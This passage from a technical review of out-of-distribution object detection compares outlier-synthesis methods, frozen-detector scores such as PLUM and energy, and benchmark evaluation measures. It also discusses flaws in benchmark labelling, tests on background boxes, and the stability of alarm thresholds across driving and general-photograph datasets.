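The amount of synthetic data mattered far less. AP on RoadObstacle was 46.4% with a quarter of the edited images and 48.7% with all of them.

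Ilyas and colleagues also trained VOS and a detector that uses no outliers on the same driving scenes. They counted every box from the second detector as "unknown". Each cell gives the recall for unknown objects, then the number of false alarms.

| Training | RoadObstacle | RoadAnomaly | LostAndFound | mAP, known classes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Known objects only | 25.5% / 144 | 60.9% / 6,772 | 28.7% / 3,932 | 42.2 |
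| VOS | 2.9% / 17 | 39.8% / 2,359 | 17.3% / 921 | 42.0 |
| SynOE-OD | 85.2% / 471 | 57.3% / 1,222 | 64.6% / 2,565 | 40.6 |

VOS misses nearly every small obstacle, as expected of a method that can't add boxes. SynOE-OD finds most of them but lowers mAP by 1.6 points. About half of its alarms are false on RoadObstacle, and about two thirds are false on LostAndFound, another set of road hazards.

This is the best evidence for using outliers, because no score computed on a frozen detector's boxes can recover an object the detector missed. The extra class, which did very badly in VOS, works here, probably because it comes with real image regions and good boxes. Ilyas and colleagues report neither FPR95 nor AUROC, so the comparison below can't include SynOE-OD.

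### Consulting a second model at test time

Other methods leave the detector unchanged and use a large pretrained model to check its boxes. Lee and colleagues cite several, most of them from 2026.

*Detecting Out-of-Distribution Objects through Class-Conditioned Inpainting* (2026) uses an image generator to erase the object in a box and paint a new one of the class the detector named. If the detector calls a moose a pedestrian, the generator paints a pedestrian, which looks very different from the moose. A painted pedestrian would match a real pedestrian much more closely.

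*SAM3-O2D2* (2026) uses class names to prompt SAM 3, a model that outlines the objects matching a phrase. *UNI-OOD* (2026) uses a vision-language model, which measures how well an image matches a text, and covers both single objects and whole images. *Learning Latent Concepts for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Objects* (2026) also uses a pretrained model. All three need a second large network while the detector is in use, and in a car that may matter more than a few points of FPR95.

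With these methods, it is unclear whether a moose still counts as unknown. It meets the benchmark's definition because it is missing from the detector's list of classes. But the second model has very probably trained on pictures of moose paired with the word. If so, the system as a whole is recognising a familiar animal for which the detector has no class.

This may be fine for an engineer. Most things that turn up unexpectedly on a road, such as animals and lost furniture, are common in web photographs, and there is no reason to ignore a model that can recognize them. The result is weaker evidence about rarely photographed objects, like a new kind of vehicle or a piece of broken machinery. We can't use the benchmark to separate these cases, because its unknown objects are mostly often-photographed things like giraffes and pizzas.

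Outlier methods can pick up the same outside knowledge in training. Liu and colleagues removed every proposed object that matched a class in the test data, so SyncOOD's classifier never trains on synthetic images of those classes, such as giraffes. Its pretrained models supply training images of other objects and aren't used at test time.

SynOE-OD's list shares 20 of its 90 classes with the test sets. For the version built on Grounding DINO, removing those 20 lowered AP on LostAndFound from 29.2% to 25.6%. Removing 20 of the other 70 classes instead lowered it to 25.1%, so training on a variety of classes seems to matter more than training on the objects in the test sets.

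That experiment does not change the pretraining. The other SynOE-OD detectors start from weights trained on COCO, which has labelled boxes for sheep, and RoadAnomaly contains flocks of sheep. With no training on outliers, Grounding DINO reaches an AP of 48.3% on RoadObstacle, almost the same as the smallest SynOE-OD detector.

Frozen detectors with an ImageNet backbone, including PLUM, have the same problem to a lesser degree. A test could address it by giving the second model the true name of each unknown object, then separating the results for objects the model finds from those for objects it misses. Only the results for the missed objects would measure how well the system handles things that are new to all of its parts.

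### What a fair comparison requires

Two methods should be compared on the same trained detector, because the backbone also affects the results. When Du and colleagues replaced ResNet-50 with RegNetX, the FPR95 of VOS on BDD100K fell from 44.3% to 36.6%, about half the improvement the outliers had given over the energy score.

The methods being compared should score the same boxes, selected with the same confidence threshold. This isn't always possible, because a retrained detector draws different boxes. If retraining makes the detector dismiss the strangest objects as background, those objects aren't counted, and the remaining unknowns are harder to flag. Its FPR95 could then get worse even though it mislabels fewer objects. For retrained detectors, a comparison should therefore also report the number of detections on images with unknown objects.

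Methods must also be tested on the same unknown images, and no method should be tuned on them. Results need repeated runs, because VOS's FPR95 on VOC varies by 2.9 points between runs and SAFE's by 3.8.

Lee and colleagues' re-run meets most of these conditions for scores on a frozen detector, including PLUM and SAFE. In that re-run, VOS uses its own published weights, boxes and threshold. The figures from other papers in the next table meet fewer of the conditions.

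### Results with COCO unknowns

SR-VAE and DFDD also generate features, SR-VAE with a variational autoencoder and DFDD with a diffusion model. The figures for both come from Liu and colleagues' table. GAN-synthesis trains on the images mentioned earlier, which a generative adversarial network produces. All results are percentages.

| Method | Added to the known objects | FPR95, BDD100K | AUROC, BDD100K | FPR95, VOC | AUROC, VOC | Origin of the figures |
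| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Energy | nothing | 60.0 | 77.5 | 57.4 | 83.6 | 2026 re-run |
| Energy, sampled weights | nothing | 56.4 | 82.1 | 54.8 | 84.0 | 2023 table |
| Nearest neighbours | nothing | 42.5 | 90.1 | 60.3 | 84.7 | 2026 re-run |
| PLUM | nothing | 24.4 | 95.1 | 44.2 | 91.5 | 2026 re-run |
| GAN-synthesis | generated images | 57.0 | 78.8 | 60.9 | 83.7 | VOS paper |
| VOS | generated features | 44.3 | 86.9 | 47.5 | 88.7 | VOS paper, 2023 table |
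| VOS | generated features | 45.9 | 86.5 | 46.4 | 89.6 | 2026 re-run |
| SR-VAE | generated features | 32.2 | 90.7 | 42.2 | 90.3 | SyncOOD paper |
| DFDD | generated features | 30.7 | 90.7 | 41.3 | 90.8 | SyncOOD paper |
| SAFE | altered photographs | 32.6 | 89.0 | 47.4 | 80.3 | SAFE paper |
| SAFE | altered photographs | 23.9 | 92.0 | 51.1 | 78.6 | 2026 re-run |
| SyncOOD | generated images | 22.7 | 95.4 | 36.4 | 86.5 | SyncOOD paper |

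VOS has nearly the same results in both of its rows, but SAFE's FPR95 on BDD100K differs by 8.7 points between its two rows. Chance alone probably doesn't explain this gap, because Wilson and colleagues averaged five training runs with a standard deviation of 0.8, while Lee and colleagues used one published scoring network. PLUM is clearly ahead of SAFE on BDD100K if we use the older figure, but level with it if we use the newer one, though SAFE's results on background boxes make its figure less meaningful.

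Energy and VOS both compute an energy from the detector's last layer, so comparing them shows most directly what training on outliers adds. In the 2026 re-run, outliers lower FPR95 by 14 points on BDD100K and 11 on VOC. In the 2023 table, weight sampling improves on energy by only 4 and 2 points. Training on outliers therefore helps last-layer scores much more than weight sampling does.

Methods that don't use outliers can also achieve that improvement. On VOC, SIREN retrains the detector on known objects alone and reaches an AUROC of 88.4% in the re-run, about a point below VOS. PLUM leaves the detector unchanged and beats VOS by more than 21 points of FPR95 on BDD100K. On VOC, it leads by 2 points of FPR95, which is less than the variation between VOS runs.

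SyncOOD is the strongest competitor. On BDD100K, its FPR95 is 1.7 points lower than PLUM's, a difference of about 40 detections out of 2,382, and their AUROCs are almost equal. On VOC, SyncOOD accepts about 94 fewer of the 1,216 unknown detections as known at the 95% threshold, but PLUM's AUROC is 5 points higher. An engineer who wants to accept 95% of known objects would choose SyncOOD on VOC, while one who can tolerate more false alarms might well do better with PLUM.

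On this benchmark, a method that uses no outliers can nearly match the best outlier method on driving scenes, but on general photographs, generating outliers still gives a clear advantage at the usual threshold. PLUM's AUROCs are the highest only among methods without external models, as Lee and colleagues state, so a method that uses one may do better.

The table can't separate the effect of outliers from the effect of the layer each method reads. PLUM, SAFE and SyncOOD read the backbone, while energy and VOS read the last layer, and the BDD100K results follow this difference more closely than the use of outliers. Unlike PLUM, none of the outlier methods ranks boxes within strata. In the re-run, a single threshold on the VOS score rejects 67% of known BDD100K detections in the worst stratum, compared with 53% for energy. Training SyncOOD's classifier on the res5 features that PLUM uses,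 and ranking its scores within the same strata, would show how much the outliers contribute.

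## Checking what the benchmark counts and what it misses

On BDD100K with OpenImages unknowns, PLUM and SAFE both accept about 14% of unknown detections as known. The benchmark's counting rule includes any pedestrian in the OpenImages photos and excludes every unknown object without a box. A score can also do well by responding to the look of a photo collection instead of the objects in it. Engineers can check for each of these problems before trusting a published number.

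### Known objects in the OOD images

Montoya and colleagues searched the labels of the benchmark's OOD images for known classes, then inspected the remaining images by hand. They found people or parts of people in 106 images, dining tables in 142, and other known objects in 4. "Dining table" is a VOC class, but annotators often label the forks, glasses and food but not the table, so a search of the labels misses it. For the driving detector, the team removed only images with people, which were 7 of the 1,880 COCO images and 66 of the 1,761 OpenImages images.

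He, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Hallucinations in YOLO-based Object Detection Models*, used a detector trained on more than 500 OpenImages categories to look for known objects. It found 220 in 104 of 1,852 OpenImages photographs. They estimate that known objects make up about 13% of their YOLO detectors' detections in these photographs. These numbers are rough because the checking detector makes mistakes, and because He and colleagues give one count for both tasks even though the class lists differ.

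The effect on FPR95 follows from a weighted average. If a share c of the supposed unknowns are really known objects, and the score accepts a share a of those, then

measured FPR95 = c·a + (1 − c)·F

where F is the FPR95 on real unknowns. Take c = 0.13 and a = 0.95, the acceptance rate for ordinary known objects. A score with a true FPR95 of 55% then measures 60%, and a perfect score measures 12%. Known objects in the OOD set therefore do the most damage to the results of the best scores. If Faster R-CNN detects as many known objects in these photographs as YOLO does, the 14% for PLUM and SAFE may be close to the lowest value the images allow. The limit would be lower if many of the known objects look odd to a driving detector, as a close-up portrait might.

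He and colleagues measured the effect by deleting the 104 photographs, which lowered FPR95 by 9.9 points on VOC and 5.6 points on BDD100K. Deleting a whole photograph also removes any real unknowns in it, so some of the drop may come from their removal.

Differences in software between teams can affect a score as much as differences in images. For the energy score on BDD100K with COCO unknowns, Montoya and colleagues report an AUROC of 72.4%, while Lee and colleagues got 77.5% in their re-run. The two sets of COCO images differ by only 7 photographs, too few to explain the 5-point gap.

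To check a new test set, an engineer can sort the detections on the OOD images by score and look first at those scored as most familiar, because any known objects should mostly be among them. The VOC task has only 1,216 detections on COCO images, so one person could look at all of them in a day.

### Unknown objects in the ID images

The reverse error is harder to fix. VOC test photographs include penguins and camels, which belong to none of the 20 classes. When the detector draws a box around a camel and the score flags it as unknown, the benchmark counts this as a false alarm, as with the lamp in the first section's invented table.

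He and colleagues estimate that 430 of the 4,952 VOC test photographs contain such objects, 746 in all. For BDD100K, they estimate 8,129 objects in 1,652 of 10,000 photographs. If each of the 746 VOC objects gets a box and the energy score flags 43% of them, the same share as for COCO unknowns, about 320 of the 858 alarms that the benchmark counts as false would be correct, more than a third. Leaving these objects out of the ID set would also lower the threshold, so the score would catch more unknowns.

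He and colleagues describe two possible repairs. Annotators could label every unknown object that the detector boxes in the ID images, or the evaluation could treat every box without a matching label as unknown. The second option takes little work, but it would count a distant car that an annotator overlooked as an unknown object.

He and colleagues also found that some real birds in VOC with rare shapes or colours get higher OOD scores than most unknowns. They recommend reporting results with and without these atypical objects. The result without them helps explain why a threshold is so high, but it shouldn't replace the full result, because a detector in use will also encounter unusual-looking birds.

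### A remedy that removes boxes

Besides correcting the evaluation, He and colleagues propose changing the detector. They synthesize images that resemble the known classes overall but differ in detail, and fine-tune YOLO to treat the objects in them as background. A separate OOD score then filters the remaining boxes. Together, the two steps remove 88% of "hallucinations" on BDD100K, meaning boxes with a known class name on OOD images.

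The method trains on artificial outliers, so it is not an example of detection without synthetic outlier data. Its measure of success also favors detectors that draw no boxes on OOD images, since they produce no hallucinations even if they miss every object.

Whether this is an improvement depends on which mistake matters most. He and colleagues worry about a car that brakes hard for a pedestrian who isn't there, and fewer boxes help with that. But if a moose is on the road, mislabeling it "pedestrian" would at least make the car brake. If fine-tuning makes the detector treat the moose as background, the car gets neither that warning nor an "unknown" label.

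### Objects that never get a box

The Faster R-CNN trained on BDD100K draws no box in 59% of the 1,761 OpenImages photographs, so PLUM's AUROC of 97.5% on OpenImages is calculated from only about 720 of them. On COCO, this detector draws no box in 45% of the photographs, and the one trained on VOC draws none in 36%. The share of objects ignored is higher than these shares of photographs, because a photograph with one box can still contain several objects that the detector ignored.

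Retraining changes which objects enter the test. The VOS version of the BDD100K detector draws no box in 54% of the OpenImages photographs and 40% of the COCO photographs, slightly fewer than the ordinary version.

The usual measures can be a poor guide to how many unknown objects a system finds. In an invented example, two detectors run on the same photographs, which contain 100 labelled unknown objects.

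| | Detector A | Detector B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Unknown objects with a box | 20 | 50 |
| Flagged as unknown | 14 | 25 |
| Left with a known class name | 6 | 25 |
| Without a box | 80 | 50 |
| Boxed unknowns accepted as known | 30% | 50% |
| All unknowns found and flagged | 14% | 25% |

AUROC and FPR95 include only the 20 unknown objects that detector A boxes, not the other 80. If each detector draws one box per object it detects and no others on these photographs, and its threshold accepts 95% of known detections, A's FPR95 of 30% means that it flags 14 of its 20 boxed objects as unknown. B has a worse FPR95, 50%, but flags 25 of its 50. Even a perfect OOD score could raise A's total only to 20.

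Detector B also gives 25 unknown objects a wrong name, compared with 6 for A. An engineer who is more concerned about wrong names than missed objects might still choose A, but couldn't see this tradeoff from FPR95 alone.

### Unknown recall, unknown precision and open-set error

Montoya and colleagues added measures that use the labelled boxes of unknown objects. Most of these measures come from open-set object detection, a related field in which the detector has an "unknown" class. In their benchmark, *FindMeIfYouCan*, a detection matches a labelled unknown object only if their IoU is at least 0.5.

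- Unknown recall is the number of labelled unknown objects that the system boxes and flags, divided by the number of all labelled unknown objects.
- Normalised open-set error (nOSE) is the number of labelled unknown objects that get a box but keep a known class name, divided by the same total.
- Unknown precision is the share of flagged boxes that match a labelled unknown object.

In the invented case, detector A has an unknown recall of 14% and an nOSE of 6%. It did not detect the remaining 80% of the unknown objects. If it also labeled 6 boxes on walls and shadows as unknown, its unknown precision would be 14/20, or 70%.

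Earlier work on open-set detection reported a raw count of misnamed objects, so results from test sets of different sizes couldn't be compared. nOSE fixes this by normalizing the count. But a low nOSE can come from either a good OOD score or a detector that draws few boxes, so it is only meaningful alongside unknown recall.

Unknown precision, the share of alarms that are right, is also easy to misread. *FindMeIfYouCan* computes it on OOD images, from which the team removed all known classes, so false alarms on known objects don't affect it. On a real road, where nearly all detections are of known objects, it would be much lower.

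### Near, far and farther objects

Montoya and colleagues sorted the OOD images for the VOC detector into a near group, with objects that resemble a known class, and a far group with the rest. The near objects include zebras (horse), foxes and bears (dog), leopards (cat), laptops (television) and beds (couch). The team added new photographs to both groups and checked each one by hand. The OOD images for the BDD100K detector form a third group, "farther", because they scored as less similar to the driving scenes, using an image-comparison model, than the near and far images did to VOC.

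The table gives their results, in percent, for the energy score on the ordinary Faster R-CNN. The boxed-objects column is the sum of unknown recall and nOSE.

| Unknown objects | Boxed | Unknown recall | nOSE | Unknown precision | AUROC |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| COCO, near | 40.8 | 24.8 | 16.0 | 75.9 | 86.5 |
| COCO, far | 19.7 | 9.9 | 9.8 | 66.3 | 82.3 |
| OpenImages, near | 33.3 | 15.2 | 18.1 | 73.6 | 81.5 |
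| OpenImages, far | 12.4 | 6.6 | 5.8 | 70.1 | 81.8 |
| COCO, farther | 5.0 | 3.0 | 2.0 | 22.9 | 72.4 |
| OpenImages, farther | 4.0 | 3.4 | 0.6 | 22.1 | 73.3 |

All scores for a given detector are computed on the same boxes, so the share of objects that get a box should be the same for every score. In the published results, this share varies from 40% to 45% for the near COCO objects, so the first column is approximate.

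AUROC hardly differs between near and far objects from OpenImages, while unknown recall differs by more than a factor of two. The two metrics diverge even more for LaRD, a score similar to PLUM that averages an intermediate feature map inside each box and measures how far that average is from known objects. On BDD100K with OpenImages unknowns, LaRD reaches an AUROC of 97.7% and an FPR95 of 8.6%, but its unknown recall is 3.4%. (The AUROC and FPR95 are the best of three variants.) LaRD separates unknown from known objects very well among the boxes it receives, but the detector draws boxes around only about 4% of the labelled unknowns.

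Montoya and colleagues did not test PLUM, but it scores boxes from the same public detector, so its unknown recall on the farther images can't be much above 5% unless the confidence threshold is lowered.

Across all the detectors and methods tested, AUROC and FPR95 correlate moderately with unknown recall and nOSE, with strengths between 0.56 and 0.70. Neither correlates with unknown precision. A better AUROC is therefore some evidence that a system finds more unknown objects, but the evidence is weak when the systems use different detectors.

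### Why resemblance helps and hurts

A zebra resembles a horse, so the detector gives it high logits. These give it an energy score typical of a known object, but they also put its box above the confidence threshold. A pizza produces a weaker response, so its box is more likely to be discarded before any OOD score is applied. Image classifiers label every image and have no such filter, so for them near classes are harder to detect as OOD than far ones.

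Montoya and colleagues conclude that near objects are easier to find and easier to confuse with known classes. Their Faster R-CNN results support the first claim more clearly than the second. Among COCO objects that have a box, the energy score flags 61% of near objects and 50% of far ones. With OpenImages, it flags 46% of near objects and 53% of far ones. Near objects have a higher nOSE mainly because they get more boxes, and only partly, if at all, because they are more likely to be confused with known classes once they have a box.

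Averaged over detectors and methods, systems find about 14% of near unknowns. In the farther group, scores that use the logits find about 3% and scores that use features find about 9%. This gap comes almost entirely from one transformer detector, RT-DETR, so it is weak evidence that feature-based scores are better across detectors. On RT-DETR, the feature-based scores find about 25% of the farther COCO objects and 15% of the farther OpenImages objects, while the energy score finds none. On Faster R-CNN, both kinds of score find between 1% and 4% of the farther objects.

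RT-DETR had an advantage over the other detectors because Montoya and colleagues started it from weights trained on all of COCO's classes. It had already learned from labelled boxes of giraffes and pizzas before it was trained on road scenes. It also ran with a confidence threshold of 0.25, compared with 0.40 for Faster R-CNN in Lee and colleagues' experiments, although confidences from the two designs aren't directly comparable. The 9% is therefore weak evidence of how well a feature-based score would find objects that are new to the whole network.

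### Getting more boxes from a frozen detector

Recall on farther objects is low partly because training treats unlabelled objects as background. UNKAD, Fontanel and colleagues' method, includes a rule meant to recover such objects at test time.

If the classifier calls a proposal background but its objectness exceeds a limit τ, the rule marks the proposal as unknown. The limit comes from the objectness values ω of proposals that match labelled objects:

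τ = mean(ω) + λ · standard deviation(ω)

Fontanel and colleagues set λ to 1. If the values followed a normal distribution, only about 16% of the proposals on known objects would pass, so the limit is strict.

In UNKAD, this rule works alongside a classifier trained on stand-ins for unknown objects. The rule needs no such examples, so an engineer could try it on a frozen Faster R-CNN if the software still gives access to the proposals. It would add boxes on background clutter as well as on moose, so the test should measure unknown recall, unknown precision, and the number of extra alarms on ordinary road scenes.

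### What incomplete labels do to these measures

Unknown recall and unknown precision depend on labels that COCO and OpenImages don't fully provide. Suppose detector A also flags 10 real unknown objects that no annotator labelled. Its precision falls from 70% (14/20) to 47% (14/30), even though the 10 extra detections are correct. Its recall stays at 14%, because the total includes only labelled objects.

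On the farther images, fewer than a quarter of the boxes flagged by energy match a labelled unknown object. Some of the rest are probably on walls and shadows, while others may be on unlabelled objects or fit too loosely. Telling these cases apart requires looking at the images.

The labels also determine what counts as one object, and unknown recall gives each object equal weight. The near group for COCO includes spoons, forks, carrots and cups because they resemble parts of a dining-table scene, so each spoon counts as much as a zebra. A system that finds every animal but misses all the cutlery could have low recall and still be useful on a road.

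The IoU requirement can be too strict for the same purpose. A box that covers a moose and a lot of the road beside it may have an IoU of 0.4, and the benchmark then counts the moose as ignored, even though a car could still brake for it.

AUROC and FPR95 avoid these problems because they use no labelled unknown boxes. Montoya and colleagues recommend reporting both kinds of measure. For a particular application, an engineer could label only the objects that matter, such as anything on the road surface larger than a football, and compute unknown recall on those.

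### Testing boxes without objects

The background-box test that cast doubt on SAFE in the previous section works for any score. For each detection, Lee and colleagues place a box of the same size at a random position in the same photograph where it overlaps no detection, or skip the detection if there is no room. They score these background boxes and compute the AUROC between those from ID photographs and those from OOD ones.

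The table shows how far each score's AUROC is from the ideal of 50%, in percentage points.

| Score | VOC, COCO | VOC, OpenImages | BDD100K, COCO | BDD100K, OpenImages |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Energy | 5.2 | 0.1 | 13.7 | 15.4 |
| Nearest neighbours | 8.6 | 0.0 | 7.9 | 4.2 |
| VOS | 8.9 | 0.8 | 12.8 | 13.1 |
| SAFE | 20.7 | 39.3 | 43.3 | 43.5 |
| PLUM | 5.3 | 23.5 | 3.7 | 5.9 |

PLUM's background AUROC is within 6 points of the ideal 50% on three pairings, but it is 73.5% on VOC with OpenImages unknowns. Part of PLUM's 94.5% on real detections in that pairing may therefore come from the look of the photographs. Subtracting the extra 23.5 points wouldn't correct for this, because a score can respond to both the photograph and the object, and the two effects don't simply add up. PLUM's 91.5% with COCO unknowns is the safer figure to quote for VOC.

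PLUM's good result on BDD100K is more surprising, since the ID photographs there are road scenes and the OOD photographs are not. A score could easily have used that difference, as SAFE apparently does.

The test is imperfect because the detector misses most unknown objects. Background boxes avoid only the objects it found, so some "empty" boxes in the OOD photographs must contain an unknown object, which a good score should rate as unfamiliar. The features inside a box also carry some information from its surroundings, which may include the detected object. Both effects can push the AUROC away from 50% even if the score doesn't respond to photographic style. But they should affect COCO photographs too, so they don't easily explain why PLUM's AUROC is so much farther from 50% with OpenImages.

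An engineer can reduce the first effect by checking a few hundred background boxes by hand and discarding any that contain objects. The test needs no labels or retraining, so it is worth running.

### Taking known and unknown objects from one collection

A more direct test removes the difference between the datasets that supply the known and unknown objects. In *Incremental Object-Based Novelty Detection with Feedback Loop*, Caldarella, Ricci and Aljundi (2023) criticize the usual benchmarks for taking these objects from different datasets, because a method can then succeed mostly by detecting the change of dataset. The known test objects also usually come from the same dataset as the training images, so the detector has been trained on images in their style.

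Their own benchmark takes both known and unknown objects from a single dataset that the detector was not trained on. Existing methods did much worse on it. According to Lee and colleagues' summary, VOS in particular largely lost its advantage when both kinds of object came from COCO.

On the 2022 benchmark, VOS beats the energy score by about 6 points of AUROC when the known objects come from VOC and the unknown ones from COCO. If most of that lead depends on the change of dataset, an engineer whose known and unknown objects are all filmed by the same camera would gain little from training on VOS's synthetic outliers.

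Lee and colleagues' own check suggests otherwise. When they also took the known objects from COCO, AUROC changed by only 0.1 points for VOS and fell by 1.2 points for energy, so VOS kept its lead.

The two tests differ in ways that might explain the disagreement. Lee and colleagues used only known detections with the correct class and an IoU above 0.3 with a labelled object, which excludes many of the doubtful detections that make known objects hard to accept. Their unknown objects still came from photographs without any VOC class, so the scenes around known and unknown objects could differ even within COCO. No one has tested whether either point is the cause, and the size of VOS's real advantage is still uncertain.

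Photographs that contain both known and unknown objects would give a stricter comparison. If a dog and a fox appear in the same picture, they share the same camera, lighting and compression, so a score can separate them only by what is in or around each box. COCO has many photographs that mix VOC classes with other labelled objects, so a team could test energy, VOS and PLUM on them without collecting new data.

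## Moving between general photographs and driving scenes

A score that works well on everyday photographs may separate known from unknown objects less well with a road camera, because the detector has learned different classes from different pictures. The alarm threshold may stop working when the camera moves to another city or it starts to rain. A score that reliably flags giraffes and pizzas may also miss a tyre lying in the road. Each of these problems needs its own test. The 2022 benchmark tests how well a score works with each of its two detectors, but provides little evidence about thresholds or objects on real roads.

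### How the ranking changes

In their re-run, Lee and colleagues applied the same scores to two Faster R-CNN detectors, one trained on VOC and one on BDD100K. All figures are AUROC percentages.

| Score | VOC, COCO | BDD100K, COCO | VOC, OpenImages | BDD100K, OpenImages |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Maximum softmax | 83.2 | 75.9 | 81.4 | 77.1 |
| ODIN | 83.3 | 74.4 | 82.6 | 76.2 |
| Energy | 83.6 | 77.5 | 82.6 | 79.2 |
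| Nearest neighbours | 84.7 | 90.1 | 82.0 | 90.8 |
| ViM | 74.6 | 90.4 | 72.2 | 90.7 |
| Mahalanobis | 58.0 | 88.1 | 55.4 | 87.1 |
| PLUM | 91.5 | 95.1 | 94.5 | 97.5 |

Scores that use only logits do worse on BDD100K than on general photographs, while those that measure how far a feature vector is from known ones do better. Mahalanobis improves by 30 points, from a score not much better than guessing. Gram matrices also use features but do worse on BDD100K. In the VOS paper, their AUROC with COCO unknowns falls from 79.9% to 74.9%.

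Distance-based methods also do better on BDD100K than on VOC with Deformable DETR. With COCO unknowns, the Mahalanobis distance rises from 50.4% to 79.9%, and nearest neighbours from 59.5% to 87.6%. The nearest-neighbour figures are slightly optimistic, because Lee and colleagues used the number of neighbours that worked best on each set of unknowns.

For a frozen Faster R-CNN, energy is a sensible first choice on VOC, where nearest neighbours gain little over it. On BDD100K, however, nearest neighbours lead energy by more than 11 points with either set of unknowns. Nearest neighbours are therefore a much safer choice for an engineer who can't test on both kinds of image.

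The gains for Mahalanobis and ViM are less dependable because both scores need accurate boxes. When Lee and colleagues shifted the boxes on BDD100K with COCO unknowns, AUROC fell by 15.4 points for Mahalanobis, 11.7 for ViM and 5.5 for nearest neighbours, but rose by 0.3 for energy. Nearest neighbours would still have the highest AUROC of the four, at about 85%, but Mahalanobis would drop to 73%, below energy. If a detector places its boxes less accurately in a new setting, Mahalanobis could lose its advantage over energy.

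In Zhang and colleagues' results, weight sampling also improves detection with the energy score more on driving scenes (4.7 points on BDD100K) than on general photographs (0.3 points on VOC). The energy score has more room for improvement on BDD100K, which may fully explain the larger gain.

### Visual distance, box sizes and number of classes

Moving from VOC to BDD100K changes the known objects, the training pictures, the number of classes and the unknown objects all at once. For example, a COCO photograph of a dog can serve as an unknown for the driving detector but not for the VOC detector. The benchmark therefore can't isolate the cause of the new ranking, but some of Lee and colleagues' other results help to narrow it down.

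The previous section's test on background boxes can show whether a score improves on BDD100K just because it responds to the look of the images. For nearest neighbours with COCO unknowns, the background AUROC is about as far from 50% on BDD100K as on VOC, so the look of the images doesn't explain the improvement. For Mahalanobis, the distance from 50% grows from 4.4 points on VOC to 14.4 on BDD100K, so part of its gain could come from the look of the images.

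Energy's departure also grows, but its AUROC on real detections falls. Lee and colleagues report only the size of each departure, not its direction. If empty patches of COCO photographs get more familiar energy scores than empty patches of road, the difference between the collections would lower energy's AUROC.

Box sizes differ between the two tasks. On BDD100K, 89% of known detections are in the smallest of PLUM's four size levels, while on VOC the four levels hold 20%, 22%, 29% and 29%. A single pool of VOC boxes therefore mixes sizes much as the earlier toy example did, while a pool of BDD100K boxes contains mostly small ones. If this explains the gap between the datasets, comparing boxes only within strata should close it. The next table shows the AUROC of PLUM's distance at different layers, with COCO unknowns.

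| Layer | VOC, together | BDD100K, together | VOC, within strata | BDD100K, within strata |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| res5 | 74.0 | 93.5 | 91.5 | 95.1 |
| Last feature vector | 59.4 | 87.4 | 64.8 | 86.5 |
| Logits | 78.1 | 85.8 | 77.1 | 83.2 |

At res5, comparing within strata shrinks the gap from 19.5 points to 3.6, so box size and border contact account for most of it. On the last feature vector, which the ordinary Mahalanobis distance uses, the gap shrinks only from 28.0 points to 21.7. Errors in estimating the covariance don't seem to explain the remaining gap, since PLUM's distance includes a correction for them but does only 1.4 points better than the ordinary version on the pooled VOC boxes.

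The driving detector has 10 classes and the VOC detector has 20. Fewer classes leave fewer places in feature space where an unknown object would look familiar, which could help distance scores. But if Lee and colleagues are right about why late layers do badly, a network with fewer classes to separate should discard more of what distinguishes unknown objects. The driving detector's late features should then work worse than the VOC detector's, but they work better. The earlier image-classification results also count against class count as the only explanation, because Mahalanobis and energy each won on one set of 100 classes. Training a VOC detector on only 10 of its 20 classes and testing it on the same unknowns would measure the effect of class count directly.

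None of these explanations accounts for the fall in energy. One reason may be that the driving detector assigns lower confidence to known objects. The confidence threshold that works best on known objects is 0.40 for BDD100K and 0.57 for VOC, so the BDD100K evaluation includes known objects with weaker responses, which would overlap more with the unknowns.

The logits themselves still contain useful information. PLUM's distance scales each set of logits to length 1, which removes their size and leaves the pattern across classes. On the driving scenes in BDD100K, this distance reaches 85.8%, 8 points more than energy gets from the same logits. On the everyday photographs in VOC, it reaches 78.1%, 5 points less than energy. The pattern seems to be a better guide than size on driving scenes, but a worse one on everyday photographs.

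### Keeping an old threshold

You can't tell from published FPR95 values whether a threshold set on one dataset still works on another, because the benchmark sets a new threshold for each dataset, using the same known test detections that it then evaluates. AUROC doesn't help either, since it is computed without choosing a threshold.

For example, suppose the scores of known and unknown objects are both normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, and unknown objects average 2 points higher. An engineer sets the threshold on a dry day so that 5% of known objects raise an alarm. Then the weather changes, and every score moves by the same amount.

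| Change in all scores | False alarms, old threshold | Unknowns flagged, old threshold | AUROC | FPR95 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| −0.5 | 2% | 44% | 92% | 36% |
| 0 | 5% | 64% | 92% | 36% |
| +0.5 | 13% | 80% | 92% | 36% |
| +1 | 26% | 91% | 92% | 36% |

AUROC and FPR95 are the same in every row, although the alarm behaves very differently from row to row. A rise in the scores is easy to notice because the driver or operator gets too many alarms, but a fall is more dangerous because the system raises fewer alarms while missing more unknown objects.

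A new camera can also change the false-alarm rate just by changing the mix of box sizes, as in the earlier toy example. Using a separate threshold for each stratum, as in PLUM, prevents this. It doesn't help if fog makes cars of the same size look less familiar.

Lee and colleagues also prove a bound for PLUM that holds even when the reference boxes don't match the new detections. At alarm level α, up to a chosen maximum of 10%, the false-alarm rate in a stratum is at most

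α + δ

For each distance large enough to trigger an alarm at the 10% level, an engineer subtracts the share of reference boxes beyond that distance from the share of new known boxes beyond it. The largest difference is δ.

On the benchmark's validation images with Faster R-CNN, δ in the worst stratum was 3.0 points on VOC and 5.2 on BDD100K. With all reference boxes in one pool, it was 27.0 and 49.1. These images come from the same collections as the training images, so the small values are weak evidence of how large δ would be in another city. An engineer can check a new city by repeating the procedure on known objects filmed there. This requires a fair number of reference boxes, because chance alone produces differences of about 1/√n with n boxes, or 10 points with 100.

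### The self-aware detection test

*Towards Building Self-Aware Object Detectors via Reliable Uncertainty Quantification and Calibration* (Oksuz, Joy and Dokania, 2023) introduces Self-Aware Object Detection, a test that includes changed conditions and has one version for general photographs and one for driving. The detector must give calibrated confidences for its detections and an uncertainty estimate for the whole scene. Oksuz, Joy and Dokania criticise earlier tests for handling OOD detection improperly and for checking confidence without considering both the class and the position of a box.

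| Test images | General photographs | Driving scenes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Known objects from a different collection than the training images | Obj45K | BDD45K |
| Corrupted versions of those images | Obj45K-C | BDD45K-C |
| Images without known objects | SiNObj110K-OOD | SiNObj110K-OOD |

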